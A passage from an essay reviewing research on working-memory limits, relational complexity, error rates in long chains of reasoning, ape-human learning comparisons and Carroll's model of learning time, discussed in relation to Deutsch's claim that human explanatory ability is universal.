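Seven is too high an estimate for the capacity of working memory alone, because people who repeat digits also rehearse them silently and group some of them together. The letters "fbicbsibmirs" are twelve separate items to most readers, but only four chunks to someone who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. An experimenter who doesn't know how a person grouped the letters therefore can't tell how many chunks a score represents. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, dealt with this by collecting experiments that left people little chance to rehearse or form new groups.

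In a 1960 experiment, George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. When they tried to report the whole display, they got about four letters right. They had seen more than that, because when a tone immediately after the flash told them which row to report, they could name most or all of its letters. When the tone came a second later, they could name about 1.3 of the row's four letters, equivalent to about four of the twelve.

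In 1997, Steven Luck and Edward Vogel tested people's memory for coloured squares. They showed between one and twelve squares for a tenth of a second, left the screen blank for nine-tenths of a second, and then showed the squares again, sometimes with one colour changed. People only had to say whether anything had changed, so they could not forget some squares while writing down others. They were nearly perfect with up to three squares, slightly worse with four and much worse with more.

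Cowan and his colleagues distracted people with a computer game that involved rhyming pictures while a voice read out digits they had been told to ignore. Sixteen times in a session, the game stopped and people had to report the digits they had just heard. Adults put about 3.5 digits in the right places, compared with 5.4 when they had listened on purpose. The score for ignored digits stayed the same however long the list was, as expected if memory has a fixed limit. If people had remembered half of every list, they would have scored higher on longer ones.

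From these and other experiments, Cowan concluded that the average adult can hold three to five chunks. Individuals ranged from about two to almost six, so one healthy adult may hold more than twice as much as another, although Deutsch would call both universal explainers. A graduate student who spent months on tests like Luck and Vogel's also reached about six.

Researchers still disagree about what limits working memory. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* describes two schools. One argues that working memory has about four slots, and that people guess when asked about an item that didn't get one. The other argues that people divide a single resource among any number of items, and remember each less precisely as the number grows. If the second school is right, people still remember the items they seem to have lost, but too imprecisely to use them.

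*Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings* (Oberauer, 2019) examined the mistakes people make when they memorise a list of words and then have to pick out a particular one. People made more errors with longer lists, but the wrong word they chose was nearly always another one from the same list. So they still remembered the words but had lost track of which word belonged where. This matters for explanations, which consist largely of links between things. A row of coloured squares tests such links only in a very simple form.

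### Four variables at once

The Australian psychologist Graeme Halford has argued for decades that working memory limits the relations people can process. In 1998, Halford, Wilson and Phillips proposed in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* that the difficulty of a thought be measured by its relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together. "A whale is bigger than a dolphin" relates two things, addition relates three numbers, and a proportion such as 4/8 = 12/24 relates four. They argued that adults can manage about four variables at a time. A task's relational complexity is that of its most complex step, however many steps it has. Counting peas, for example, can take a long time but never requires a person to consider many variables together.

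Halford and three colleagues tested the limit directly in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic, such as cakes, and an incomplete description that participants had to complete so that it matched the graph. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience reading this kind of data.

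The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake, the interaction is two-way. If the difference between chocolate and carrot is greater when the cakes have icing, the interaction is three-way. It is four-way if the effect of icing on that difference also depends on whether the cakes are low in fat.

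An interaction is hard to understand one variable at a time. If people give fresh chocolate cake 10 points, frozen chocolate cake 2, fresh carrot cake 2 and frozen carrot cake 10, then fresh and frozen cakes both average 6, as do chocolate and carrot cakes. Anyone who looks only at freshness or only at flavour will find no pattern, even though people strongly prefer chocolate cake fresh and carrot cake frozen.

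The experimenters also controlled how much people had to read. Every variable had two values, and the crucial comparisons set two smaller problems against one larger problem with the same total number of bars. For example, they compared a pair of two-way interactions with one three-way interaction, using eight bars in both cases. A difference in performance therefore could not come from the size of the graph alone.

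The participants read such graphs as part of their work, but their accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Their confidence fell as well. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press account of the study, quotes participants who said "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track."

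The limit of four variables depends partly on how one counts. For their 1998 article, Halford and colleagues asked 30 similar academics for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. Halford and colleagues took the three-way answer as evidence for a limit of four because they counted the thing measured, such as how much people like a cake, as a further variable. In the 2005 study, the researchers instead counted a four-way interaction as four variables, and the wording encouraged participants to treat the preference for fresh cakes as a single thing. A five-way interaction also has 32 combinations of values, so participants may have failed partly because they had more to search through. Halford and colleagues call the limit soft, which seems right. The experiment shows that performance drops sharply at around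 four or five variables in a task that people can't easily split.

Ordinary language can produce a similar overload. Chomsky argued that people fail to follow sentences like the one about the key, the guard and the warden because their memory is limited. Halford and colleagues describe more precisely what a reader has to do, using the example "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." The reader must find the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two, with almost no clues from meaning or grammar. These decisions have to be made together, because none is certain until the reader has understood the whole sentence. Edward Gibson and James Thomas found in 1999 that English speakers often judge a sentence of this kind just as acceptable when its middle verb is missing, even though the omission makes it ungrammatical.

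The same facts are easy to follow in the sentence "The man saw the girl who met the boy who slept," because the reader can match each verb to its subject before reaching the next verb. Rewording removes the difficulty, so the difficulty came from the word order rather than the meaning.

### Practice and what it transfers to

Deutsch could say that explanations are like the second sentence, because once someone finds a better arrangement, nobody needs to hold six things in mind any more. There is good evidence that people can get far past the usual limit in this way. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student, S.F., whose digit span rose from seven to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half. S.F. was a keen runner and remembered digits as running times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, nearly a record for the mile. He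 later combined these times into larger groups.

His working memory itself seems to have stayed as small as anyone's. He put only three or four digits in each group and three or four groups in each larger group. When the experimenters switched from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six.

Chess players show a similar pattern. In 1973 Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds each. The master put about 16 pieces back in the right places and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. Later studies found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards, probably because some familiar patterns arise by accident. Cowan reports that Fernand Gobet and Simon found that experts hold larger chunks than other players but not a larger number of them.

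Practice on memory tasks in general has had disappointing results. *‘DNB’ directory*, a bibliography on Gwern's website, lists a 2020 study by Rodas and Greene in which such training did not improve fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. It also lists a 2020 online study of more than a thousand users of brain-training programs, in which training habits were not associated with general benefits to thinking.

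People overcome the limit on working memory one subject at a time, because they have to build the necessary chunks for each subject separately. S.F. needed hundreds of hours of practice to become extraordinary at remembering digits, but remained ordinary at remembering letters. A mind with forty places in working memory could use that capacity on any new subject from the start.

People can also form rough chunks within seconds. Superbia‑Guimarães and Cowan (2026), in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, asked 181 people to remember up to four sets of three items, such as three colours followed by three shapes. The participants recalled more than the usual three or four items, apparently because they quickly linked the items in each set and kept only a pointer to the set. But the links were often incomplete, and for each further item they recalled from the later sets, they lost a fraction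 of an item from the first.

A speedometer reduces distance and time to one number, so a driver can think of 60 kilometres an hour as a single chunk. Physics students build acceleration from velocity in this way, and then force from mass and acceleration, without ever handling more than four variables at once. But Halford and colleagues point out that nobody can use the relations inside a chunk while it remains packed. To see that speed quadruples when a car covers twice the distance in half the time, the driver has to think about speed, distance and time again. Chunking therefore fails, even with well-learned chunks, if a problem requires the relations inside several of them at the same time.

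### Problems that resist splitting

Splitting a problem into steps avoids some of the errors caused by limited working memory. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* mentions an experiment in which people taking an intelligence test could deal with each rule separately. Even participants with low IQs could then solve the problems, which suggests that they had trouble combining the rules rather than understanding them.

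A person with a pencil can also split the interactions about cakes into smaller steps. A four-way interaction has 16 bars. The person can subtract them in pairs to get eight differences, subtract those in pairs to get four, and continue until one number is left. This takes 15 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. But an interaction among *n* variables takes 2ⁿ − 1 subtractions, so each new variable roughly doubles the work. Ten variables take 1,023 subtractions, and twenty take about a million, or some 2,900 hours at ten seconds each. The final number also gives only the size of the interaction, so a person might calculate it correctly and still not understand what it means.

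Halford and colleagues offer a test of whether a relation can be split into simpler ones. Suppose that John played tennis at the school, and that John and Mark both played soccer at the park. These facts can be split into two lists, one of who played what and one of where each game took place, and recovered exactly by combining the lists. Now add that Mark also played soccer at the school. The first list has John playing soccer and the second has soccer at the school, so combining them gives the false result that John played soccer at the school. Using two lists that share the person or the place, rather than the game, also produces false results. To know who played what and where, a person must therefore consider the player, game and place together.

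A logician can get around the test by naming every event. If JTS stands for John's game of tennis at the school, then "JTS involves John", "JTS involves tennis" and "JTS involves the school" each relate only two things. Combinatory logic uses the same kind of move. Halford and colleagues reply that someone has to consider the person, the game and the place together to create the name, so the name helps only afterwards. This reply is not quite decisive, since one could first name "John's tennis" and then add the school. Their stronger argument is that people who meet a new problem are unlikely to have suitable names ready.

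Halford, Wilson and Phillips's best example is a puzzle about the days of the week: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly hard. If Sunday is day 1, the puzzle has the same form as *x* + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, where *x* is tomorrow, and anyone who knows a little algebra can quickly work out that *x* is 4, or Wednesday. In *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, their reply to critics, they explain that people have already learned how to split the equation into steps. For the puzzle, people have to plan the steps themselves, and they can't do that until they understand how its parts fit together.

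If this is right, some problems could remain difficult even for someone with plenty of paper, because they can be split into parts only after seeing a structure too large to hold in mind. The limit would apply mainly to the first person to solve such a problem, since a teacher can show the split to people who could never have found it. People also find splits by trial and error, without first seeing the whole. The experiments do not show that any important explanation is beyond both methods, but they give a definite reason why one might be.

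John Sweller's *Can we measure working memory without contamination* (1998), one of several objections published with the 1998 article, argues that it is hard to tell whether people fail because a relation is complex or because they lack expertise. Halford, Wilson and Phillips answer that in their studies, younger children who had mastered every part of a procedure still failed when the task combined more variables. Training helped only children who were old enough to have the capacity. The academics in the 2005 experiment were experienced, but probably not with four-way interactions, which few researchers ever have to interpret, so Sweller's objection still has some force there.

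*On the psychological reality of parallel relational architectures* (1998) argues that people handle many of the tasks Halford cites one step after another, without combining several variables. Halford, Wilson and Phillips reply that people do so whenever they can, but that this works only for a restricted range of tasks. *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough* (Pascual-Leone, 1998) disputes how Halford and his colleagues count variables in particular cases, including proportions. They accept that a person can check 4/8 = 12/24 by working out each side separately, but insist that understanding why this works requires all four numbers. In both exchanges, a task's complexity depends on the method a person uses, which experimenters have to infer, so judging how complex a task is remains partly subjective.

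The reply also says that adults understand many complex concepts involving more than four dimensions, despite the limit of four. Halford went further in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), saying that people could not understand the world if it had five dimensions. But mathematicians have worked with five-dimensional spaces since the nineteenth century by writing down the coordinates and dealing with a few at a time. Halford is right if understanding such a space includes picturing it, which mathematicians cannot do. Otherwise, his own theory explains how they manage to understand it.

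### Long chains and small mistakes

Splitting a problem turns one hard thought into many easy steps, and a person can go wrong at any of them. If the error rate per step is *e* and mistakes at different steps are independent, the chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A person who makes one mistake in 1,000 steps on average has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

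If the person checks each step and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, the error rate falls to one in 10,000 and the chance of success rises to about 90 per cent. A second, independent check that is just as good would reduce the error rate to one in 100,000.

| Steps | No check | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |
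| 100,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Each check lets a person take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This favours Deutsch, because the length of a reliable chain grows much faster than the time spent on checking. If a check takes as long as a step, two checks triple the time per step but make the reliable chain about a hundred times as long. Under the formula, any slip also makes the whole chain fail, whereas a slip in a real argument often does no harm or produces an absurd result that someone notices.

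Actual human error rates are often much higher than one in 1,000. Adults get several per cent of single-digit multiplications wrong when they answer as fast as they can. Raymond Panko reports from a collection of spreadsheet experiments that people make mistakes in a few per cent of the cells they fill in. If the error rate were 2 per cent, only 13 per cent of spreadsheets with 100 such cells would be free of mistakes. The software engineer Watts Humphrey found that experienced programmers typically make about one mistake in every ten lines of code before they test it. At that rate nobody would ever write a correct 1,000-line program in one attempt, so working software depends almost entirely on finding mistakes afterwards.

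Checking can be slow. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, reported in 1976 that a team of about four people inspected roughly 150 lines an hour. At that speed, 1,000 lines take nearly 27 person-hours, not counting preparation. Checkers can also miss many mistakes. When Panko asked students to find mistakes he had planted in a spreadsheet, they found only 63 per cent on their own. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook on human error in nuclear power plants assumes that a checker who follows written instructions catches about 90 per cent, but the handbook relies heavily on expert judgement.

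### When checkers miss the same mistakes

Panko then put the students into groups of three, and the groups found 83 per cent of the mistakes. If the students had missed mistakes independently of one another, the groups would have found about 95 per cent. They fell short because some mistakes were hard for everyone to see. The groups found only mistakes that at least one member had already found alone.

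Different programmers make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote separate programs to the same specification, and each program was run on a million test cases. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two cases. Joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Mistakes in arithmetic also follow patterns. When people get 7 × 8 wrong, they tend to give the answer to a neighbouring problem, such as 48 (6 × 8), so a second person may well make the same mistake.

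Shared blind spots limit how much checking can reduce errors. Suppose a person makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, and one in 100 of those mistakes is of a kind that every checker overlooks. Then no number of checks can bring the error rate below one in 100,000, and the chance of completing 100,000 steps correctly cannot exceed 37 per cent. A mind with different blind spots could do better even if it made just as many mistakes overall.

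Published proofs don't come with an error rate per step, but some mistakes in them have gone unnoticed for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof of a true theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it.

People can find shared mistakes by changing the method instead of adding more people to check the work. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873. The digits were wrong from the 528th place onwards, and nobody noticed for about seventy years. D. F. Ferguson discovered the mistake in the 1940s by recalculating pi with a different formula, which kept him from repeating Shanks's error.

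## Experiments that give apes and humans the same tasks

Psychologists compare chimpanzees with people on simple tasks that both can attempt. Typically, an animal chooses between objects or touches a screen and gets food for a correct choice, while the experimenter counts trials. Psychologists use these counts to measure how fast each species learns and to find where it stops improving.

### Picking the odd one out

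In an oddity task, the experimenter puts three wooden objects on a board, two of them alike, and hides food under the odd one. The odd object changes from trial to trial, so the animal has to learn a rule rather than remember a particular object. Cantlon and Piantadosi report experiments from the 1960s in which cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800 trials. Monkeys reached 90 per cent correct after 3,508 trials and chimpanzees after 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds needed 96.

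By these counts, a six-year-old learns the rule about 23 times as fast as a chimpanzee. But the chimpanzee does learn it, and the ratio depends a good deal on the procedure. Thomas and Frost (1983) mention a related oddity task that took apes only 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060.

Children's scores also depend on how much help they get. Overman, Bachevalier and colleagues (1996), in *Children's Performance on “Animal Tests” of Oddity*, used a non-verbal procedure designed for monkeys. Children up to about six did worse than older children, who did as well as adults. But the younger children mastered the task quickly once someone told them the rule. Nobody can tell a chimpanzee the rule, so comparing the species by trial and error leaves out instruction, which is how people learn most things.

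Animals can also need different numbers of trials because they learn in different ways. In reversal learning, an animal first learns that the food is under object A, not object B. The experimenter then moves the food to B, later back to A, and so on. An animal that treats every switch as a new problem needs many trials each time, whereas one that has learned to change its choice whenever the food moves needs only one mistake, so the gap between them grows with every switch. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, apes tend to learn the general rule, while prosimians, the group of primates that includes lemurs, learn each association from scratch.

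### Remembering which came first

Cantlon and Piantadosi report that macaques needed 400 trials to tell sequences of tones apart, while people needed 30. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) gives the details. Both numbers are trials per sequence, and the people reached 90 per cent correct while the macaques reached only 70, so the real gap was larger. But the experimenters had told the people to press a button when the tones fell in pitch. The macaques had to work that out, though they already knew a similar task.

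Ghirlanda and colleagues collected 108 such experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. They propose that animals store only a fading trace of each event, not the order of events. The trace *m* of a stimulus rises towards 1 at the rate *r*ᵤₚ(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present and falls at the rate *r*ₙ*m* when it is gone, where *r*ᵤₚ and *r*ₙ are constants.

Suppose that one second of a coloured light moves its trace halfway from its current value to 1, and that a second without the light leaves a quarter of the trace. After light A and then light B, the animal has an A trace of 0.125 and a B trace of 0.5. After B twice, the A trace is 0 and the B trace is 0.75. If we plot each pair of traces as a point, AB and BB are 0.28 apart, AB and BA are 0.53 apart, and AB and AA are 0.80 apart. Animals should therefore find AB hardest to tell from BB and easiest to tell from AA, which is what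 experimenters observe. Across 68 sets of data, the model predicted animals' performance with an average error of 5.9 per cent.

None of those experiments tested great apes, so Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. A screen turned one colour and then another, and the bonobo had to press one button after a particular sequence, such as blue then yellow, and a different button after any other. After about 2,370 trials each, the bonobos still averaged close to chance. Five students learned a nearly identical task in about 22 trials, with instructions that mentioned only happy and sad faces. In a separate test, two of the bonobos matched a colour correctly 85 and 88 per cent of the time immediately after it disappeared, but were guessing after ten seconds.

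Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* that tasks using colours and buttons with no natural connection underrate animals, so these results may not show a difference in kind. In their task, an experimenter dropped a ball of paper towel and a treat into an opaque tube. If the towel went in first, it caught the treat, and the animal could get the treat by pointing to the tube. After any other sequence, the animal did better to point to a box with a less attractive treat. No chimpanzee learned this within the planned 300 trials, but one, Masindi, did after 324. Without a physical connection between the sequence and the treat, children found the task difficult until they were ten or eleven.

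In their reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) point out that people still learned far faster than Masindi and that the monkeys never got past training. They are right that one success after 324 trials doesn't close the gap. But the children's results weaken the case for a missing faculty. A nine-year-old who struggles with an arbitrary sequence task can still remember the order of words in a sentence, so failing such a task doesn't show that a mind has no memory for order.

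### A bonobo and a child with the same keyboard

One of the four bonobos was Kanzi, who is much better known for his use of language. He grew up at a research centre in Georgia among people who spoke to him and pointed to lexigrams, abstract keyboard symbols that each stand for a word. The primatologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and her colleagues compared him with a girl called Alia, who had used the same kind of keyboard since she was three months old.

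Over nine months, Alia's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, to 3.19. Kanzi's started at 1.15 and stayed there. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe both as two years old, but Kanzi was born in 1980 and was about eight by the end of the tests, so the comparison with a toddler favors him. A slow learner would eventually reach Alia's 3.19, but Kanzi's average wasn't rising, so slower learning doesn't explain the gap.

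Kanzi understood much more than he produced. The experimenters asked him and Alia to carry out hundreds of spoken requests that they hadn't heard before, such as "Put the ball on the pine needles." Kanzi got 72 per cent right and Alia 66. He could also tell a request to put water in the coke from a request to put coke in the water, which differ only in word order. Thirty years later, he could not reliably tell blue then yellow from yellow then blue. Something about the colour task itself must have made it harder for him. He might have told the drinks requests apart by a fading memory trace, since the last drink mentioned would leave the stronger trace, but the same cue should have worked for the colours.

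Kanzi had particular trouble with requests like "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly," which mention two objects and a person. Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that he couldn't keep enough things in mind at once. This memory limit explains his mistakes with such requests well, but it explains his short utterances less well, since he could follow sentences several times as long as any he produced. An ape who mostly asks for food may also have little reason to add a second symbol when one is enough.

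### Numerals

Ai, a chimpanzee at Kyoto University, learned to use numerals as labels for quantities. In 1985 the primatologist Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that she could choose the right numeral for up to six objects. She later learned the numerals up to nine, as well as zero. Each new numeral took her about as much training as the one before.

Children start in much the same way. They learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, and then "three". But at around three and a half or four, they realise that each word in the counting list means one more than the word before it, which gives meaning to every number they can name. Even at a month per numeral, Ai would have taken more than eight years to reach 100, and she still would not have known what 101 meant. Apes similarly outdo lemurs at reversal learning by learning one rule instead of many separate facts.

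To learn the rule about numbers, however, a child needs a counting list as well as the ability to notice the rule in it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, exact number concepts depend on cultural tools such as number words, so they are unique to humans but not universal among them. The Pirahã of the Amazon, for example, have no words for exact numbers.

Chimpanzees do better in a memory game with numerals. Several numerals appear on a touchscreen for less than a second before white squares cover them, and the player has to touch the squares in numerical order. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, the chimpanzees practised for a year in four weekly sessions of 50 trials, or about 10,000 trials in all. In later tests with six numerals, the chimpanzees scored 65 per cent and people scored 80 per cent. With five numerals, the chimpanzees were generally within the human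 range.

Ai's son Ayumu became famous for beating people at this game. When five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second, he got roughly 80 per cent right and university students got about 40. But the students had hardly practised, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns showed that people who practised could match him. Lind and colleagues add that all the numerals appear at once, so the game doesn't test memory for the order of events. It shows, though, that a chimpanzee can briefly keep at least five locations in mind.

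### Motivation, upbringing and small samples

An ape that knows the answer may still get it wrong because it is bored or not hungry. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest checking for this with the lapse rate, the error rate that remains once an animal has stopped improving. If a chimpanzee makes mistakes on 10 per cent of trials in a task it has mastered, then mistakes on a similar share of trials in a harder task may have nothing to do with memory. The check is imperfect, since a bored animal may also learn more slowly.

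The problem goes beyond motivation. Thomas (1980), in *Evolution of Intelligence*, argued that comparing how much better one species scores than another inevitably mixes intellectual abilities with other abilities. On this view, the ratio of 23 between chimpanzees and six-year-olds doesn't measure intelligence alone. A comparison is more informative when one species finds a rule and another never does, provided the experimenters have tried hard enough to help.

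Upbringing also matters. Kanzi picked up his first lexigrams while researchers were trying to teach them to his adoptive mother, who learned far less. So an ape that starts young among people can learn things that an adult of the same species can't, and tests of ordinary captive apes may underestimate what apes could do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that researchers often judge whole species from small, similar groups. Chimpanzee groups, for example, differ more from one another in social tolerance than chimpanzees supposedly differ from other species. Most of the experiments above involved only a few apes, and the people in them were often university students.

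Removing these confounds probably would not close the gap between apes and humans. Decades of training have produced no ape that speaks in sentences or counts without limit, though almost every child in a society with number words learns to do both. But the confounds make it hard to tell how large the gap is on any one task, and even harder to tell what causes it.

### How more memory could produce a new kind of ability

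Many theories explain human uniqueness by a single new ability, such as grammar or reading other minds. Cantlon and Piantadosi call these "silver bullet" theories. They object that apes have each of these abilities to some degree, and that apes also do worse than humans on tasks that require none of them, such as picking out the odd wooden block. In one experiment, people learned to recognise 2,500 pictures in about five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

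Their own explanation is information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning per unit of time. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Piantadosi describes an "overall general capacity difference" rather than a change in "one little piece". The theory is biologically plausible because the human brain goes on producing cortical neurons for longer before birth than other primates' brains do, and most regions of the human cortex are larger. The theory also explains why crows and their relatives do about as well as monkeys on many tasks, even though the two lineages separated over 300 million years ago. Their brains are about as densely packed with neurons as monkeys' brains are.

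According to the theory, a difference of degree in memory capacity becomes a difference of kind in what a learner can learn. A learner that can hold only three items in memory can't see the repetition in ABAB, so it can only memorise the letters.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's computer model, which searches for short programs, would favour a rule over memorising when the rule takes up less room than the sequence. For *abbabbabb*, one such program is repeat(pair(*a*, pair(*b*, *b*)), 3), which joins two *b*s, puts an *a* in front and repeats the result three times. If each operation, letter and number counts as one piece, the program has seven pieces, two fewer than the nine letters in the sequence. It also predicts the next letter. The program for *abbabb* still has seven pieces, but the sequence has only six letters, so memorising it takes less room. A learner that forgets the beginning before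 the third repetition therefore has no reason to form the rule.

By the same count, a program for ABAB takes five pieces to describe four letters, so it saves nothing. But Cantlon and Piantadosi have other reasons to think four items are important. The analogy "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates two pairs, so it requires four animals. AABB is the shortest sequence that shows a nested pattern, with one AB pair inside another, because AB alone could equally be the start of ABAB.

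The best test of the idea uses relations between relations. The experimenter shows a pair of identical cups, and the ape has to choose between a pair of identical shoes and a shoe with a ball. No object in either pair matches a cup, so the ape must match the cups to the shoes because both pairs are identical. Most apes fail, as do three- and four-year-olds, and children don't succeed reliably until about six. Chimpanzees do much better if they have already learned tokens that mean "same" and "different".

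The information-capacity theory explains this. A token replaces two objects with one item, so the chimpanzee has to compare only two items instead of four. This chunking helps apes for the same reason it helps people.

The threshold of four fits other evidence less well. Chimpanzees remember five numerals, and baboons remember the order of four locations better than chance. Some healthy adults hold only about two chunks in Cowan's tests, yet nobody doubts that they can see the pattern in ABAB. Something besides the number of items must therefore matter, perhaps how long a mind keeps them or how easily it can pass them to the systems that look for rules. Cantlon and Piantadosi include all of this in information capacity, which they admit is difficult to measure directly. Until someone measures that capacity independently of the tasks it is meant to explain, the theory can account for almost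 any result.

### Theories with a sharper break

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that the human mind differs in kind from other minds. They accepted that animals can compare things by how they look, but thought only people understand relations between relations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as a single broad ability that affects abstract thought, causal reasoning, understanding other minds and culture.

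Evidence for this view comes from a version of the matching task with sixteen objects instead of two. Animals and three-year-olds can match a group of sixteen identical shapes with another uniform group. A learner can do this by noticing how varied each group looks, without any idea of sameness. The same learners fail with two objects, which offer very little variety to notice. If animals generally succeed by using such cues, their ability differs from people's in kind rather than in degree.

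On this view, chimpanzees with tokens may be matching one token with another without understanding the relation. The token experiment is therefore compatible with both theories, though it seemed to favour the information-capacity theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi have better evidence from crows, which matched pairs by shape, colour or size without having tokens for "same" and "different". This at least shows that tokens aren't essential, though a defender of the break could still look for a perceptual cue that the crows were using.

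Esther Herrmann and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2007, the cultural intelligence hypothesis. They suggested that people are specially equipped to learn from one another, and that most other human abilities develop from what people learn this way. They gave a large set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On physical problems, such as tracking hidden food and using tools, the children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent. On social problems, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the apes about 35 per cent.

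This is a problem for the information-capacity theory, because a general advantage should have shown up on the physical problems too. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that the human advantage in abstract thinking appears only after about age three, so the children in Herrmann's study would have been too young to show it. They also argue that learning from others is unusually demanding, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. But they cite young children's faster learning as evidence of greater capacity, so it is strange that the advantage at two and a half was confined to social tasks. Herrmann's tests were also biased, because the experimenters were human and it may be easier to read the gestures of one's own species.

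In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes a "jump to universality", in which a modest improvement to a system makes its reach unlimited. Someone who records numbers with tally marks needs a thousand marks for a thousand sheep, and Roman numerals help only until the symbols run out. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, a person can write any whole number. People may have adopted the digits just to keep accounts more easily, without aiming for universality. Deutsch thinks the power to create explanations arrived in a similar way.

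Much of the evidence from apes fits this account. A child who grasps the counting rule makes the same kind of jump, but Ai doesn't. The information-capacity theory could explain what made the jump possible, if people needed a certain amount of memory to start forming general rules. The two accounts conflict only over whether further jumps are possible.

### What each theory predicts for a larger mind

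If the information-capacity theory is right, a mind with more capacity than ours should find patterns that we miss, and the difference might look to us like a difference in kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi write that some rules and patterns are "too long or complex for humans to comprehend". They also say that evolution doubled our ancestors' information-processing capacity. If one doubling helped to separate people from apes, another might have large effects too. The Carnegie Mellon article links the theory to the way AI systems often improve dramatically as they get larger.

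But the theory also gives a reason the next doubling might matter less. Cantlon and Piantadosi regard writing as capacity outside the head. A person who can't remember *abbabbabb* can write it down and look at all nine letters at once, which removes the obstacle in their model. No ape has used paper this way. A larger mind would have its clearest advantage over literate people on patterns that are hard to see even when fully written out, such as relations that a person can't split into smaller ones.

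Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli's account implies that added capacity alone would make less difference. A larger mind of our type could relate more things at once, but another gap like the one between apes and people would require another new way of representing the world. Their theory leaves open whether such a way exists, but it does provide a precedent for Rees's suggestion, because it describes a kind of thought that apes can't reach by doing more of what they already do.

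According to the cultural intelligence hypothesis, a mind larger than ours would benefit greatly from having others to learn from. Alone, it might achieve little, much as prehistoric people with modern brains invented almost nothing for long periods. A community of such minds, each able to learn what the others had discovered, could achieve far more than we do, because they would learn faster and build up more shared knowledge. People could in principle learn that knowledge too, if they had time.

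Deutsch predicts a difference only in speed and memory. He thinks explanation works like number notation. Once digits can express every whole number, a new notation may be more convenient but can't express any more of them. The comparison with primates makes this harder to accept without further argument, because apes learn a rule for reversals where lemurs learn separate associations, and children learn a rule for numbers where Ai learned each numeral separately. Deutsch can reply that number notations also improved before one became universal. But mathematicians can prove that ten digits are enough to express every whole number, and nobody has a comparable proof about human explanations.

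All of these predictions extend a trend beyond the species that anyone has tested. Cantlon and Piantadosi make no argument about differences within a species, which they say may have different causes from differences between species. Their theory therefore gives no reason to think that an adult who can hold six chunks in memory differs from one who can hold two in the way that a person differs from an ape.

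## Studies of how fast people learn and how much fits into a lifetime

People differ in how long they take to learn the same thing, and in 1963 the American psychologist John Carroll used this to redefine aptitude as the time a pupil needs to learn a task when the teaching is good. Under this definition, a pupil with low aptitude may learn as much as everyone else but take longer. Teachers had tended to think that such pupils could learn only the simplest ideas in a subject.

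This definition suits Deutsch's view because it treats differences in what people can understand as differences in how fast they learn. But it allows the time needed to exceed a human lifetime.

### Time spent and time needed

In Carroll's model, how much a pupil learns depends on the time they spend on a task divided by the time they need for it. The time needed depends on the pupil's aptitude, the quality of the teaching and how well the pupil can follow it. The time spent cannot exceed what the school allows or what the pupil is willing to put in. Carroll called this willingness perseverance, and EduTechWiki's *Carroll model of school learning* describes it as a way of defining motivation so that researchers can measure it.

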